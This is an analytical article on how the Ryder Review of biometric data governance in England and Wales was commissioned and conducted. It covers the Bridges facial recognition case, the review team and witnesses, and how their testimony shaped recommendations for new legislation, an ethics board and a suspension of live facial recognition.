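# How the Ryder Review of Biometrics Governance Was Commissioned and Conducted

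## Why the Review was commissioned and what it was asked to do

The Ryder Review is an independent legal review of how the law governs biometric data in England and Wales. The Ada Lovelace Institute (the Institute) commissioned it in January 2020 and published the resulting report, also called the Ryder Review, on 29 June 2022. The Nuffield Foundation set up and funds the Institute, a London-based body that researches data and AI. Matthew Ryder QC (Queen's Counsel, a senior barrister) wrote the report. He practises at Matrix Chambers in London, where his work includes human rights, policing and surveillance law. He was a Deputy Mayor of London from 2016 to 2018 and advised the Lammy Review, an inquiry into how the criminal justice system treats ethnic minorities.

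Biometric data is data drawn from a person's body or behaviour that can identify that person. It includes fingerprints and DNA, as well as data from faces, irises, voices and ways of walking or typing. *The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) starts from the narrower definition in UK data protection law, which covers data that concerns physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, results from "specific technical processing", and allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The numerical template that software makes from a photograph of a face meets this definition, but the photograph alone does not. "Unique" is used loosely here, since no biometric match is certain, and the High Court has said only that such data identifies people "with some accuracy".

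Most of the public argument has been about live facial recognition (LFR), in which software picks faces out of a live camera feed and checks each one against a watchlist. If the software finds a match, it alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person. It automatically deletes faces that don't match. The system processes the face of everyone who walks by, and the police are looking for almost none of them.

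### The events that led to the commission

Ryder traces the public attention to the Metropolitan Police, which used LFR at Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and South Wales Police, which piloted it in 2017 and 2018. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police credited its trials with eight arrests, and dates the start of police trials a year earlier, to 2016.

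No Act of Parliament dealt with LFR specifically. In February 2019 the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, found a "lack of independent oversight and governance" in the trials. The responsible minister, Baroness Williams, told the committee that she was "not personally concerned about whether it is lawful".

The Home Office could have filled the gap with its Biometrics Strategy, which it published in June 2018, five years after first promising one. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner (the official who oversees how police keep and use DNA and fingerprints), told MPs that the document opened like a strategy and then became a list of some of the things the Home Office was doing. It proposed no legislation for newer biometrics. The existing law, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, set rules for DNA and fingerprints but not for faces or voices. The campaign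 group Big Brother Watch put the number of custody images on the Police National Database at 23 million. Some showed people who had not been convicted, although the High Court had ruled in 2012 that keeping such images indefinitely was unlawful. Police could use these images for LFR watchlists.

On 18 July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the strategy a missed opportunity and asked the government to start again. It wanted ministers to commission an independent review of how police and others should use and keep the biometric data that the 2012 Act did not cover. Ministers would then be expected to publish the results with a government response, consult the public on their plans and introduce legislation. The committee wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in the meantime. A Home Office review of biometrics governance was already under way, but it had no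 published terms of reference and no obvious way for outsiders to take part.

The Conservative Party's manifesto of November 2019 seemed to point the same way, promising to let the police use biometrics and AI "within a strict legal framework". The party won the election in December, but by January 2020 the committee's report had gone six months without a reply. According to Ryder, the Institute then took up the committee's call itself. He wrote this in 2022, but coverage from the time is consistent with his account. Identity Week, a trade publication, described public protest, legal challenge and the committee's repeated calls for action as the background to the commission.

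The first six months of silence included a general election, so they are not all that damning. The delay that followed is harder to excuse. The government's reply appeared on 19 March 2021, the date Parliament's website gives for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021). That was 20 months after the report, whereas the government had answered the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Biometrics strategy and forensic services* (2018) in about four. Greg Clark, who by then chaired the committee and was himself a Conservative, called 20 months "an unconscionably long time" in a January 2022 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics Commissioner and Forensic Science Regulator Debate* (2022). He was also still asking what had happened to the manifesto pledge.

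The committee had designed a process in which a response, a consultation and a bill would follow the review. The Institute, a charitable body, could pay for the review in the government's place, but this did not oblige ministers to take the later steps.

### Bridges: the law changes during the Review

When the Institute appointed Ryder, the leading court decision on LFR favoured the police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had been near two LFR deployments by South Wales Police, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. He challenged the force in court with support from the campaign group Liberty, and on 4 September 2019 the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, rejected his claim on every ground.

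On 11 August 2020, about seven months into the Review, the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed much of that decision, allowing Bridges's appeal on three of its five grounds.

The most important concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is proportionate and "in accordance with the law", which requires a legal basis with rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. South Wales Police could point to the Data Protection Act 2018, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and its own policies, but none of these gave clear guidance on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could set up the cameras. The Court of Appeal's full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, calls these gaps "the two critical defects in the current legal framework".

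Bridges also won on data protection, because South Wales Police had written its impact assessment on the assumption that LFR did not infringe Article 8. He won on equality too, because public authorities must consider whether their policies might discriminate, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court added that it had seen no clear evidence of such bias.

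Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The remaining ground, which concerned a policy document under the 2018 Act, failed because both deployments took place before that Act came into force.

The court did not hold that LFR is unlawful in itself or say that Parliament had to pass a new statute. It accepted that a force's local policies can count as "law" for Article 8 if the force publishes them, and the question then is how much discretion they leave to individual officers. On a narrow reading of the ruling, better policies and a revised code would fix the problem, and the government took roughly that view. In its March 2021 reply, it described the existing framework as strong, treated the ruling as mostly confirming its position and rejected a moratorium, as Biometric Update reported in *UK government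 rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*. It also began updating the surveillance camera code.

Ryder read the judgment more broadly. In an article that month with Jessica Jones, a Matrix barrister who worked on the Review, he wrote that "the status quo cannot continue". According to Biometric Update's *UK police plan to introduce controversial biometric technology*, he held that a suitable legal framework and proper impact assessments had to come before any use of LFR. The ruling strengthened the case for reform because the country's second-highest court had found the framework deficient. But a good code might satisfy the court, so the Review's eventual call for a new statute needed support beyond *Bridges*.

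### The lesson Ryder draws from DNA

Part of that support is historical. Ryder argues in his foreword that English law "took a wrong turn" on biometric data once before and that the country risks repeating the mistake.

Ryder's account starts in 1998, when police failed, through an oversight, to destroy a burglary suspect's DNA sample after his acquittal. The sample later linked him to a rape, and a court eventually convicted him of it. This was a very sympathetic case for keeping DNA, and in 2001 Parliament changed the law to let police take DNA and fingerprints in a wide range of circumstances and hold them almost indefinitely. Within a few years the UK had the largest DNA database in the world. It included children and people who had never been charged, and young Black men were heavily over-represented.

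Domestic courts, including the House of Lords, saw little wrong with this. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2008 in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, a case about two people whose fingerprints and DNA the police had kept although neither had been convicted. The court held that keeping such data interferes with private life, and that the law must contain clear, detailed rules on matters such as how long the authorities may store the data, who may have access to it and when they must destroy it. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which limited what police could keep and created two watchdogs, the Biometrics Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The Act came eleven years after the original change in the law, and Ryder says the technology had already moved past it by then.

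The parallel is quite close in that police both times found a tool that plainly helps to catch criminals, and its usefulness drew attention away from everyone else whose data it collects. It is weaker in that Parliament made the mistake of 2001 by passing a permissive law, whereas LFR spread without any specific law. The courts also moved much faster the second time, with less than a year between the Divisional Court's approval of LFR and the Court of Appeal's reversal. Ryder wrote the foreword at the end of the process, so it explains why he came to think reform was urgent but is poor evidence of what the Institute had in mind in January 2020.

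### The terms of reference

For that, the fullest account is in the trade press. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data* describes a remit that comes down to six questions:

1. What rules currently govern the use and retention of biometric data, in the public sector and the private sector?
2. How well do those rules protect human rights, given how fast the technology is changing?
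3. Are they adequate for the police and other public authorities to use biometric technology effectively?
4. Are the existing definitions of biometric data sufficient?
5. What further protection would keep people from ethnic minorities from being put at a disadvantage?
6. Where is reform most needed, so that biometric data serves the public interest and respects human rights?

This is much wider than the committee had asked for. The committee wanted options for data outside the 2012 Act and was thinking mainly of policing. The Institute added companies, which brought in a different body of law because the Human Rights Act generally binds only public authorities.

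The question about effective use by the police extended the remit beyond civil liberties complaints. Unclear rules are also a problem for officers. Wiles had told MPs that most of the police service would like a proper legal framework, because without one each new biometric trial would face a challenge in court.

The question about definitions matters because data protection law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when the purpose of processing is to identify someone uniquely. A system that scans faces to sort people by race or sex, without identifying them, can fall outside that protection. Lawyers call this classification or categorisation, and whether a new law should cover it became one of the Review's main issues.

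The Institute had already largely decided that reform was needed, which was one of the matters its reviewer would have to consider. Its director, Carly Kind, said when she announced the Review that reform was "both necessary and urgent". Her slides for a talk that month, *Facial Recognition and Biometrics* (Kind, 2020), listed three things the Institute was doing: the legal review, a Citizens' Biometrics Council drawn from the public, and campaigning for a voluntary pause on further deployments. Ryder says that the Institute supported the work "without ever seeking to direct it", and there is no particular reason to doubt him. MPs and the Biometrics Commissioner also shared the Institute's view that reform was needed, but in January 2020 it was much less settled what sort of reform there should be.

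### The plan, and why it stopped at the Scottish border

Under the announced plan, Ryder would deliver his final report in October 2020, about nine months after the launch. He would hire two researchers or junior barristers, hold two public evidence sessions in spring 2020 alongside the meetings of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, and consult a group of outside specialists three times. He would also take account of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill and the responses to the Scottish Parliament's consultation on it. The report came out 20 months late, largely because of the pandemic.

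When LSE (2020) announced on 28 January that one of its academics would advise the Review, it noted that the Metropolitan Police had just decided to use LFR operationally on London's streets. The force was about to move from the trials that had prompted the concern to regular use.

The review covered only England and Wales, probably because Scotland, which has its own legal system and controls its own policing, had already done the equivalent work. An independent advisory group under the solicitor advocate John Scott QC had recommended a code of practice and a commissioner for biometric data, as Biometric Update reported in *Scottish Independent Advisory Group recommends oversight measures for police biometrics system*. The Scottish Government then consulted the public and introduced its Bill on 30 May 2019, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill Stage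 1 Report* (2019). The Bill reached its final debate on 10 March 2020, only weeks after Ryder's appointment, as Paul (2020) wrote in *MSPs to Vote on DNA and Fingerprint Data Storage Law*. The Commons committee had held up this sequence as the example for Westminster to follow. A review of Scottish law at that point would have examined rules that were still changing, while England and Wales had no comparable process for a review to disrupt.

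Ending the Review's remit at the Scottish border makes more sense for policing than for business. Data protection law and the Human Rights Act apply across the UK, and a shop in Carlisle that scans its customers' faces has the same data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, as a shop in Dumfries.

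## Who carried out the Review and whom they heard

Ryder worked with three colleagues, one more than planned. Jessica Jones, his co-author on the *Bridges* article, was a barrister at Ryder's chambers. Samuel Rowe was a pupil barrister (in the supervised final stage of training) at 5 Essex Court, another London set of chambers. Javier Ruiz was an independent consultant on data ethics.

Ryder doesn't say how they divided the work. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Samuel Rowe contributes to Independent Legal Review* (2022), Rowe supplied legal analysis and helped to draft the chapters on the current legal and policy framework. These chapters set out how human rights, data protection and equality law apply to biometric data, and the recommendations build on them, so the most junior lawyer helped to write an important part of the report. Ruiz brought experience of policy on open data, online safety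 and state surveillance.

None of the four was a computer scientist or biometrics engineer, as Ryder admits. He says that the team read the technical literature "to the best of our abilities", that several members had experience of analysing technical systems, and that the Advisory Board helped.

### The Advisory Board

The Advisory Board had seven members. Two were legal academics, Lilian Edwards at Newcastle and Marion Oswald at Northumbria. Two came from the University of Southampton: Anneke Lucassen, a professor of clinical genetics, and Pamela Ugwudike, a criminologist. Edgar Whitley taught information management at the London School of Economics, and Renate Samson was a policy adviser at the Open Data Institute. Matthew Rice was Scotland Director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and other digital rights. The Review misspells two of these names, as "Lillian" and "Lucasson",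 and both errors remain in a copy that the Institute put online in June 2025.

Judging by these posts, the Board had no computer scientist either. Whitley probably came closest. He had coordinated research for the LSE Identity Project, which studied the government's plans for biometric identity cards, and he co-chaired a privacy advisory group at the Cabinet Office, according to LSE. This is expertise in how governments buy and run identity systems, which is different from technical knowledge of how face-matching algorithms fail.

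This didn't matter much for most of the Review's work. The Court of Appeal, for example, didn't need to work out how South Wales Police's software functioned to find that the force had failed to check it for bias. The gap is more of a problem on questions such as how accurate a system must be before the police may use it. In his first recommendation, Ryder calls for an accuracy assessment before anyone tests or uses a system on the public, but he sets no figure.

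The plan was for Ryder to consult the Board three times. He reports "several meetings", at which members suggested sources and contacts and asked questions that helped to steer the work. It is a little unclear how long they all stayed involved. Northumbria University's *Ada Lovelace Institute (External organisation)* gives Oswald's term as 24 January to 30 September 2020, which would have ended before the first interview on Ryder's list. But Ryder still names her as a member and thanks her, so the university may have copied the dates from the original timetable.

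### Independence from the Institute and from campaigners

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for the Review and had already taken a public position on one of the main questions. When it published *Beyond face value* in September 2019, it called on companies to stop selling and using facial recognition temporarily while it consulted the public. Carly Kind said, "The UK is not ready for facial recognition technology." The survey results in *Beyond face value* were more mixed than that. Half of the 4,109 UK adults surveyed by YouGov supported a voluntary pause in sales of facial recognition to the police, but 49% supported its use in everyday policing, provided there were safeguards. The Institute has since described itself as having "led the call for a moratorium or pause".

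In 2022 Ryder recommended that everyone, including police and companies, suspend the use of LFR in public until a new statute and a code of practice were in place. This was quite close to the original position of the Institute, which funded his review. Where he argues for the suspension, Ryder cites Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Microsoft, the Commons committee and several others who wanted some kind of halt, but he doesn't mention that the Institute had wanted one too. He should have mentioned it there, because a sceptical reader would want to know.

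The similarity is weak evidence that the Institute influenced him. The Commons committee had asked for a moratorium before the Institute did, and by the time Ryder wrote, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police. His proposals also differed from the Institute's in detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022), issued the same day as the Review, calls for a moratorium on public services using biometrics to pick one person out of many or to sort people into categories. Ryder's moratorium covers only LFR but extends to private companies. He considered a ban on sorting people by characteristics such as race but decided he hadn't received enough evidence to support one.

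Ryder writes that his team had "full independence" from the Institute. He thanks six of its staff by name, including Madeleine Chang, who wrote *Countermeasures*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's own policy report on biometrics. He doesn't explain in his method chapter whether any of them read or could comment on drafts. Apart from his word, the best evidence of independence is that the Review's proposals differ from the Institute's. If the Institute shaped the outcome, it more plausibly did so at the start, by choosing a human rights barrister and setting his questions. It also named the Advisory Board when it launched the Review, so it may well have helped choose the members.

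Outsiders didn't always distinguish the Review from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The New Statesman reported that the Institute had become "the latest British organisation to call for an end" to live facial recognition, and mentioned Ryder afterwards. The Institute encouraged this reading to some extent, since its *Biometrics* page presents the Review as part of its own programme.

Two of the people involved, Rice and Ruiz, had ties to the Open Rights Group, a campaigning group. Rice was on its staff. Open Rights Group's *Javier Ruiz* describes Ruiz as its former Policy Director and a member of its Advisory Council. On 5 November 2020, while the Review's interviews were under way, the group published a briefing under his name on the trade deal between the UK and Japan. The Review gives Rice's post but not Ruiz's former one. According to a footnote, an annex contains short CVs of the team, but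 the annex has only one line for each person, and Ruiz's reads "Independent Consultant on data ethics".

People committed to stronger privacy protection sat on both bodies. Nobody on either list held a post in a police force or a biometrics company, so no one was obviously placed to balance their views. These ties don't show that the Open Rights Group influenced the text, since Rice only gave advice and Ruiz was one of four. Ryder also declined to recommend the permanent ban on LFR that Liberty and Big Brother Watch urged.

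The article in which Ryder and Jones called for change after *Bridges* is a better reason for caution. It appeared on the Institute's blog about two months before the first interview on Ryder's list. Many lawyers would have read the judgment the same way, but Ryder and Jones had publicly said that reform was needed before they heard the witnesses. The interviews could therefore do more to shape their view of what the reform should be than of whether it was needed.

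### The desk research

Ryder describes three strands of work: research, interviews and meetings with the Advisory Board. For the research, the team read reports by British bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute; the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the government on data and AI; and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They also read the official reports of the various commissioners. They used American material from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre in New York; the American Civil Liberties Union; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests the accuracy of face recognition algorithms. They also used EU material from the European Data Protection Board, the Commission and the Parliament.

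The academic reading was mostly social science and humanities research on surveillance and the social effects of algorithms. The technical reading covered accuracy, bias, training data and newer kinds of biometrics, and some of it came from companies such as Facebook and Google. Ryder singles out the trade site Biometric Update as a source of news.

Ryder's method chapter doesn't explain how the team searched for this material or decided what to leave out. Lawyers rarely explain this, and the omission matters little for statutes and judgments, since anyone can check whether the account of the law is right. The report reproduces legislation and the EU's draft AI Act on 120 of its 220 pages. The omission matters more for social and technical research, where another team might have picked different studies.

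The strands also overlap, so when a report and a witness agree, the same person may be behind both. Amba Kak of AI Now was a witness, and she edited a collection of essays that Ryder quotes. He also relies on a chapter in it by Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, who was another witness. Oswald, of the Advisory Board, co-wrote a RUSI report on police algorithms that Ryder endorses in his recommendation on LFR. The CDEI had commissioned that report, and three CDEI staff gave evidence. Ryder points out the connection when he quotes AI Now, but not when he draws on Oswald's report. Some overlap was unavoidable because there are only so many experts on British biometrics law.

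### The interviews

Ryder says that the interviews underpinned the recommendations. The team held them remotely because of the pandemic, with one person or a small group at a time, and each lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. The team chose themes in advance and asked everyone about *Bridges*, but left room to follow each witness's interests and expertise. The method chapter doesn't list the themes, but the headings of the evidence chapter give a fair idea of them: the legal framework, *Bridges*, regulators, ethics, accuracy and bias, and public opinion.

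Ryder lists 17 sessions held between 8 October 2020 and 9 February 2021. Eleven were with one person and six were with two or three. Based on the lengths he gives, the sessions totalled between 17 and 26 hours.

| Type of witness | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 6 | Paul Wiles, Biometrics Commissioner; Gillian Tully, Forensic Science Regulator; Tony Porter, Surveillance Camera Commissioner; three staff of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) |
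| Police forces and the College of Policing | 5 | One from the Metropolitan Police, one from West Midlands Police, three from the College |
| CDEI | 3 | Three staff |
| Campaign and research groups | 3 | One each from Liberty, Big Brother Watch and AI Now |
| Ministers | 2 | Baroness Williams and Kit Malthouse |
| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill | 2 | Two officials |
| Barristers | 2 | Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters, Cloisters Chambers |
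| Police ethics | 1 | Suzanne Shale, London Policing Ethics Panel |
| Academics | 1 | Daragh Murray, University of Essex |
| **Total** | **25** | |

The Review's account of its interviews is not quite consistent. Ryder writes that the team heard 24 people and held the first interview in September 2020. The annex names only those who agreed to be on the record, yet it lists more than 24 people and no September interview. An unnamed witness could explain the September date but would raise the total further, so at least one of the figures is probably a slip. There are other inconsistencies, such as the date of the CDEI interview, which is 16 October in the annex but 9 December, the day of Porter's interview, in a footnote.

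The Review names its two Scottish witnesses inconsistently. The annex lists them as Elaine Hamilton and David Scott and connects them with the Scottish Bill, but a footnote calls them Elaine Scott and David Hamilton "from Police Scotland". If the footnote is right about their employer, the number of police witnesses rises from five to seven, making police the largest group. None of these errors affects a recommendation, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully.

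The team also had several off-the-record conversations, which Ryder calls useful background. He doesn't say how many or with what sort of people, so readers can't tell how much they affected his thinking.

Ryder had access to senior people, including the two ministers, who spoke to his team on 20 October 2020, five months before the government replied to the Commons committee. All three specialist regulators took part. The team also heard from police officers, campaigners and the ICO, so the contributors represented most sides of the argument over police use of LFR.

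The witness list covers everything else much more thinly. It includes no private companies, although the terms of reference covered the private sector. Ryder says that public bodies were more willing to engage, but he doesn't say how many companies the team approached. It must have been possible to find one. A director of Yoti, which sells digital identity checks, sat on the oversight group of the Institute's parallel project with members of the public, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*. Two of Ryder's witnesses, Ali Shah of the ICO and Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police, sat on the same group.

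South Wales Police is also missing from the list of witnesses, although Liberty, which backed the case against the force in *Bridges*, is included. The list has no hospital or school, and no organisation that specifically represents ethnic minorities, even though one of the six questions in the terms of reference was about protecting them. Ryder doesn't discuss these absences.

The Ryder Review discusses the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office on ethics. The team was "unable to arrange an interview" with the group's members and used its publications instead. Ryder gives no reason. The gap is awkward because he later recommended a national ethics board that would draw on the group's experience.

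### Public sessions and delays

The biggest departure from the plan concerns the two public evidence sessions. Kind had also said, in the slides *Beyond Face Value*, that the Review would "take public evidence", but Ryder's method chapter describes only private interviews and conversations. Lockdown is an obvious reason for not holding the sessions in person in spring 2020, but Ryder never mentions them or explains why the team didn't hold them online later. A parliamentary committee would normally publish a transcript of its witnesses' evidence, whereas readers of the Review have to rely on the passages that Ryder chose to quote or summarise.

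Ryder blames the pandemic for the delays, which is convincing for the first part of the delay. The team had to arrange remote interviews, and the first listed interview took place in October 2020, the month the final report was due. The last took place in February 2021. In March 2021, Peppin (2021) wrote in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, the Institute's report on its work with the public, that the legal review was expected in the spring. The review appeared in June 2022, 16 months after the last listed interview.

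The pandemic doesn't explain those 16 months nearly as well. Lockdown also forced the Citizens' Biometrics Council to interrupt its workshops and move them online, but it finished them in October 2020, and Peppin's report came out five months later. Ryder refers only in general terms to "COVID-19-related delays". He evidently spent part of the time keeping up with events, since his report covers the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 and guidance on LFR that the College of Policing issued in March 2022.

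The updates made the Review more useful on the law, but the testimony was not updated. The witnesses spoke before the EU published its draft, so the chapter on the draft relies on the team's own reading of it. The police witnesses spoke at least a year before the College's guidance existed. By the time the Review came out, Wiles, Porter and Tully had all left their posts, and the government had merged Wiles's old job with Porter's.

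## How testimony became recommendations

The Review's evidence chapter takes up 12 pages and its recommendations take up 33. Much of the extra length comes from published material, which Ryder uses most heavily where his witnesses disagreed or had little to say. The witnesses came close to agreeing on new legislation, but hardly any of them could say much about private companies.

### New legislation

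Ryder writes in his evidence chapter that none of the people he interviewed thought the current legal framework was fit for purpose, though in his executive summary he writes that "nearly all" of them thought it was inadequate. Someone can hold that view without wanting new legislation. Lindsey Chiswick, Director of Security at the Metropolitan Police, thought guidance on live facial recognition would be enough. She is the only witness Ryder names as disagreeing with what he calls an "almost complete consensus" for legislation.

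Daragh Murray, who has studied police use of LFR, told the team that relying on the common law "could lead to arbitrariness". Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was "unimpressed" that the police thought they only had to publish guidance. Detective Chief Superintendent Chris Todd of West Midlands Police gave the most telling support, since he would have to work under any new rules. He said officers were applying laws written before the technology became normal and had to decide case by case. But Ryder slightly overstates how far the police agreed. In the evidence chapter, "some police experts" favour legislation, while in the recommendations chapter, police witnesses "generally embraced" the need for it.

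The two ministers' place in the consensus is doubtful. Baroness Williams and Kit Malthouse said they wanted rules that would place the legality of police use "beyond doubt", but were vague about how to create them. In January 2022 Malthouse told a House of Lords committee that the courts should test new police technology and that new legislation could "stifle innovation", according to Computer Weekly's *Urgent need for new laws to govern biometrics, legal review finds*. The Review came out five months later, but its evidence chapter gives only what he said in 2020.

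Chiswick's position also has academic support. The legal scholar Asress Gikay argued in 2023 that existing law could cope with LFR if guidance and policies supplemented it (Biometric Update, *UK academic argues for local policy updates on live facial recognition*). He wanted a national policy against using LFR for minor crimes, but thought police forces could adopt the technology without an Act of Parliament. This is a reasonable reading of *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal accepted that local policies can count as law.

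Ryder thinks the guidance on live facial recognition that the College of Policing issued in March 2022 is probably the most detailed in policing. Under it, a senior officer who isn't running the operation should authorise each deployment in writing. But forces may depart from the guidance, so it can't guarantee that they all act in the same way.

Witnesses had much less to say about the content of a new law, and Ryder admits that most hadn't thought about it much. They tended to prefer a technologically neutral law, which would regulate biometric data based on why someone uses it and how far this interferes with people's rights. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called this "a risk-based approach". She placed LFR among the most harmful uses and one-to-one matching, which checks that a person is who they claim to be, among the least harmful.

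Two barristers, Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters, supplied one of the main ideas behind the proposed law. They pointed out that people can sue after someone has breached their rights, but that the law does too little to prevent the breach. This "strongly persuaded" Ryder. Under his proposal, anyone who wanted to test, pilot or use a biometric system on the public would first have to do the following:

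- publish an assessment of its effects on equality
- publish an assessment of its effects on the privacy of individuals and groups
- assess its accuracy
- analyse whether the use is necessary and proportionate
- refer the plan to an ethics board, if the user is a public body.

Ryder also wants users to get authorisation from a statutory body, or at least consult it, before they adopt a new technology or use an old one in a new way. This is a little awkward because most witnesses had rejected warrants as cumbersome and opaque. Approval for each new kind of use would probably be less of a burden than a warrant for each deployment, but he doesn't explain the difference.

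All the witnesses thought codes of practice or guidance would have to fill in the details. Ryder borrows the model for these from Scotland, where the police must comply with the Biometrics Commissioner's code. A breach isn't an offence, but the Commissioner can issue a compliance notice, and a force that ignores the notice is in contempt of court.

Almost all the witnesses also agreed that oversight was confusing. Gillian Tully, then the Forensic Science Regulator, pointed out that no regulator seemed to be responsible for biometrics in the family courts. Even the ministers divided the subject, with Williams responsible for biometrics and Malthouse for facial matching. The witnesses disagreed about the remedy. The ICO thought it could handle oversight within its existing remit, while Porter wanted to keep a specialist commissioner. The Ryder Review recommends a prominent, well-resourced commissioner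 and leaves open whether that person should be part of the ICO.

### A national ethics board

Ryder describes his exchanges with witnesses most fully when he discusses ethics. The Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police had ethics panels, but most forces had none. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group advised only the Home Office, and few witnesses seemed to know of it. The idea of a national board was popular. Todd wanted to extend the West Midlands model across the country, and the College of Policing called a national body "a good thing". Suzanne Shale, who chaired the London panel, saw value in outside scrutiny but warned that organisations can easily ignore an outsider's advice.

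The team then asked two harder questions:

1. Should the law require the police, and perhaps other bodies, to submit planned uses of biometric technology to the board before deploying it on the public?
2. Should the board be able to veto a deployment?

The team made clear that either rule could have exceptions, for example in an emergency.

Most witnesses who worked in or with the police opposed compulsory referral. Chiswick said it was unnecessary because the police would want the board's opinion and ask for it anyway. The College of Policing agreed. The team replied that, if so, a legal duty would do the police no harm, since it would only make them do what they already intended. As the discussion went on, it became clear that these witnesses objected partly on principle, because they thought the police should always be free to choose whether to refer. That made Ryder wonder how effective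 a board could be if the bodies it scrutinised decided what it saw.

This second argument is better than the first. A duty to refer adds no work only if it covers the same cases that the police would have referred voluntarily. Chiswick was talking about important issues, whereas Ryder recommends that public bodies refer almost every proposed use of biometric technology on members of the public. A state school wanting to take fingerprints for lunch payments would apparently have to refer its plan. The Metropolitan Police's complaint about "more hoops to jump through" is reasonable for a duty this broad. Ryder doesn't estimate how many referrals the board would receive or how long they would take.

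Witnesses generally agreed that the board should only advise, although the College of Policing could imagine it having a veto in "exceptional circumstances". Ryder agreed with the police that the board should not have a veto and left the final decision with the body that wants to use the technology, but he disagreed with them on referral.

To address the risk that Shale described, Ryder recommends that the board publish its advice, and that a public body that goes ahead against it publish its reasons before the deployment, within 14 days. In his executive summary and detailed discussion, the 14 days run from the decision to reject the advice, but in the heading above that discussion they run from the advice itself. A force that took three weeks to decide and published its reasons the next day would meet the first deadline and miss the second. The inconsistency isn't serious, because he says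 that others should settle the timing.

### Suspending live facial recognition

Witnesses disagreed much more about LFR. Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted a total ban because they thought no safeguards could remove the harm to human rights. Liberty thought fixing the software's errors would only lead to "the perfection of surveillance technology". Chiswick thought guidance was enough, and others thought better law and more accurate software could at least reduce the harm. Ryder recommended suspending all public and private use until a new statute and code were in place, but he doesn't report that any witness asked for this.

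One of Ryder's two main reasons is the number and variety of people who had publicly called for a halt. Besides the campaigners, he cites IBM, which stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon, which paused police use of its software for a year. WebRoots Democracy, a British group, wanted a "generational moratorium" lasting several decades. These measures differ a good deal, but they support Ryder's claim that a suspension wasn't a "radical position". They are weaker evidence that a suspension was right.

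The other, stronger reason is *Bridges*. Some witnesses, including government ministers, thought the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition lawful, when it had found it unlawful. The only ministers on the witness list are Williams and Malthouse, whom the team interviewed ten weeks after the ruling.

Ryder traces the mistake to two misunderstandings. Some witnesses thought police use of LFR was lawful because the court had held that the police have a common-law power to use it. But a public body can use a power unlawfully, just as a police officer who has the power to search people can carry out an unlawful search. South Wales Police had the power to use LFR, but the rules governing it left officers too much discretion, so using it breached the right to private life. Other witnesses reasoned that the force hadn't "broken" any law, overlooking the court's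 findings that the legal framework was inadequate and that the force had failed to assess the effects of LFR properly.

The ministers' view was partly right, because the court hadn't held that LFR is always unlawful. Still, people who thought the police had won would see little reason to change the rules. Ryder also worried that bodies writing their own LFR guidance disagreed about what *Bridges* meant, which strengthens his case for a single binding code.

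*Bridges* supports a suspension of police use better than a general one. It was a ruling about a police force under Article 8, and Ryder notes that the Human Rights Act generally doesn't bind companies. He argues that private LFR is no less intrusive when public authorities can get access to it. This is a good reason to cover companies that work with the police, but not a shop that shares nothing with them.

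Porter, one of Ryder's witnesses, objected to the suspension soon after the Review came out. He had left office and become chief privacy officer at Corsight AI, a facial recognition company, so he had a commercial interest. *‘Unethical’ not to use LFR as a force for good* (Jacques, 2022) reports that he supported a new legal framework but thought it unethical not to use LFR when it could save lives. He also warned that legislation can take years, whereas a strong regulator could start immediately. He was right about the delay, as the Home Office didn't open a consultation on a new framework until December 2025. A suspension would therefore have lasted well over three years.

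A later judgment also weakens the case for suspension. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's use of LFR did not breach human rights law, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, another of Ryder's witnesses, brought the challenge with a volunteer whom police had wrongly detained after an LFR match. Ryder wrote in 2022 that it was not possible "at present" to deploy LFR compatibly with human rights. A court has since accepted police use of LFR without the new statute he thought necessary, though the ruling doesn't prove him wrong about 2022.

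### Classification

Ryder had very little testimony on classification. Few witnesses had thought about systems that use biometric data to sort people without identifying them. Those who had thought about them agreed that such systems could intrude seriously on people's rights and needed careful regulation.

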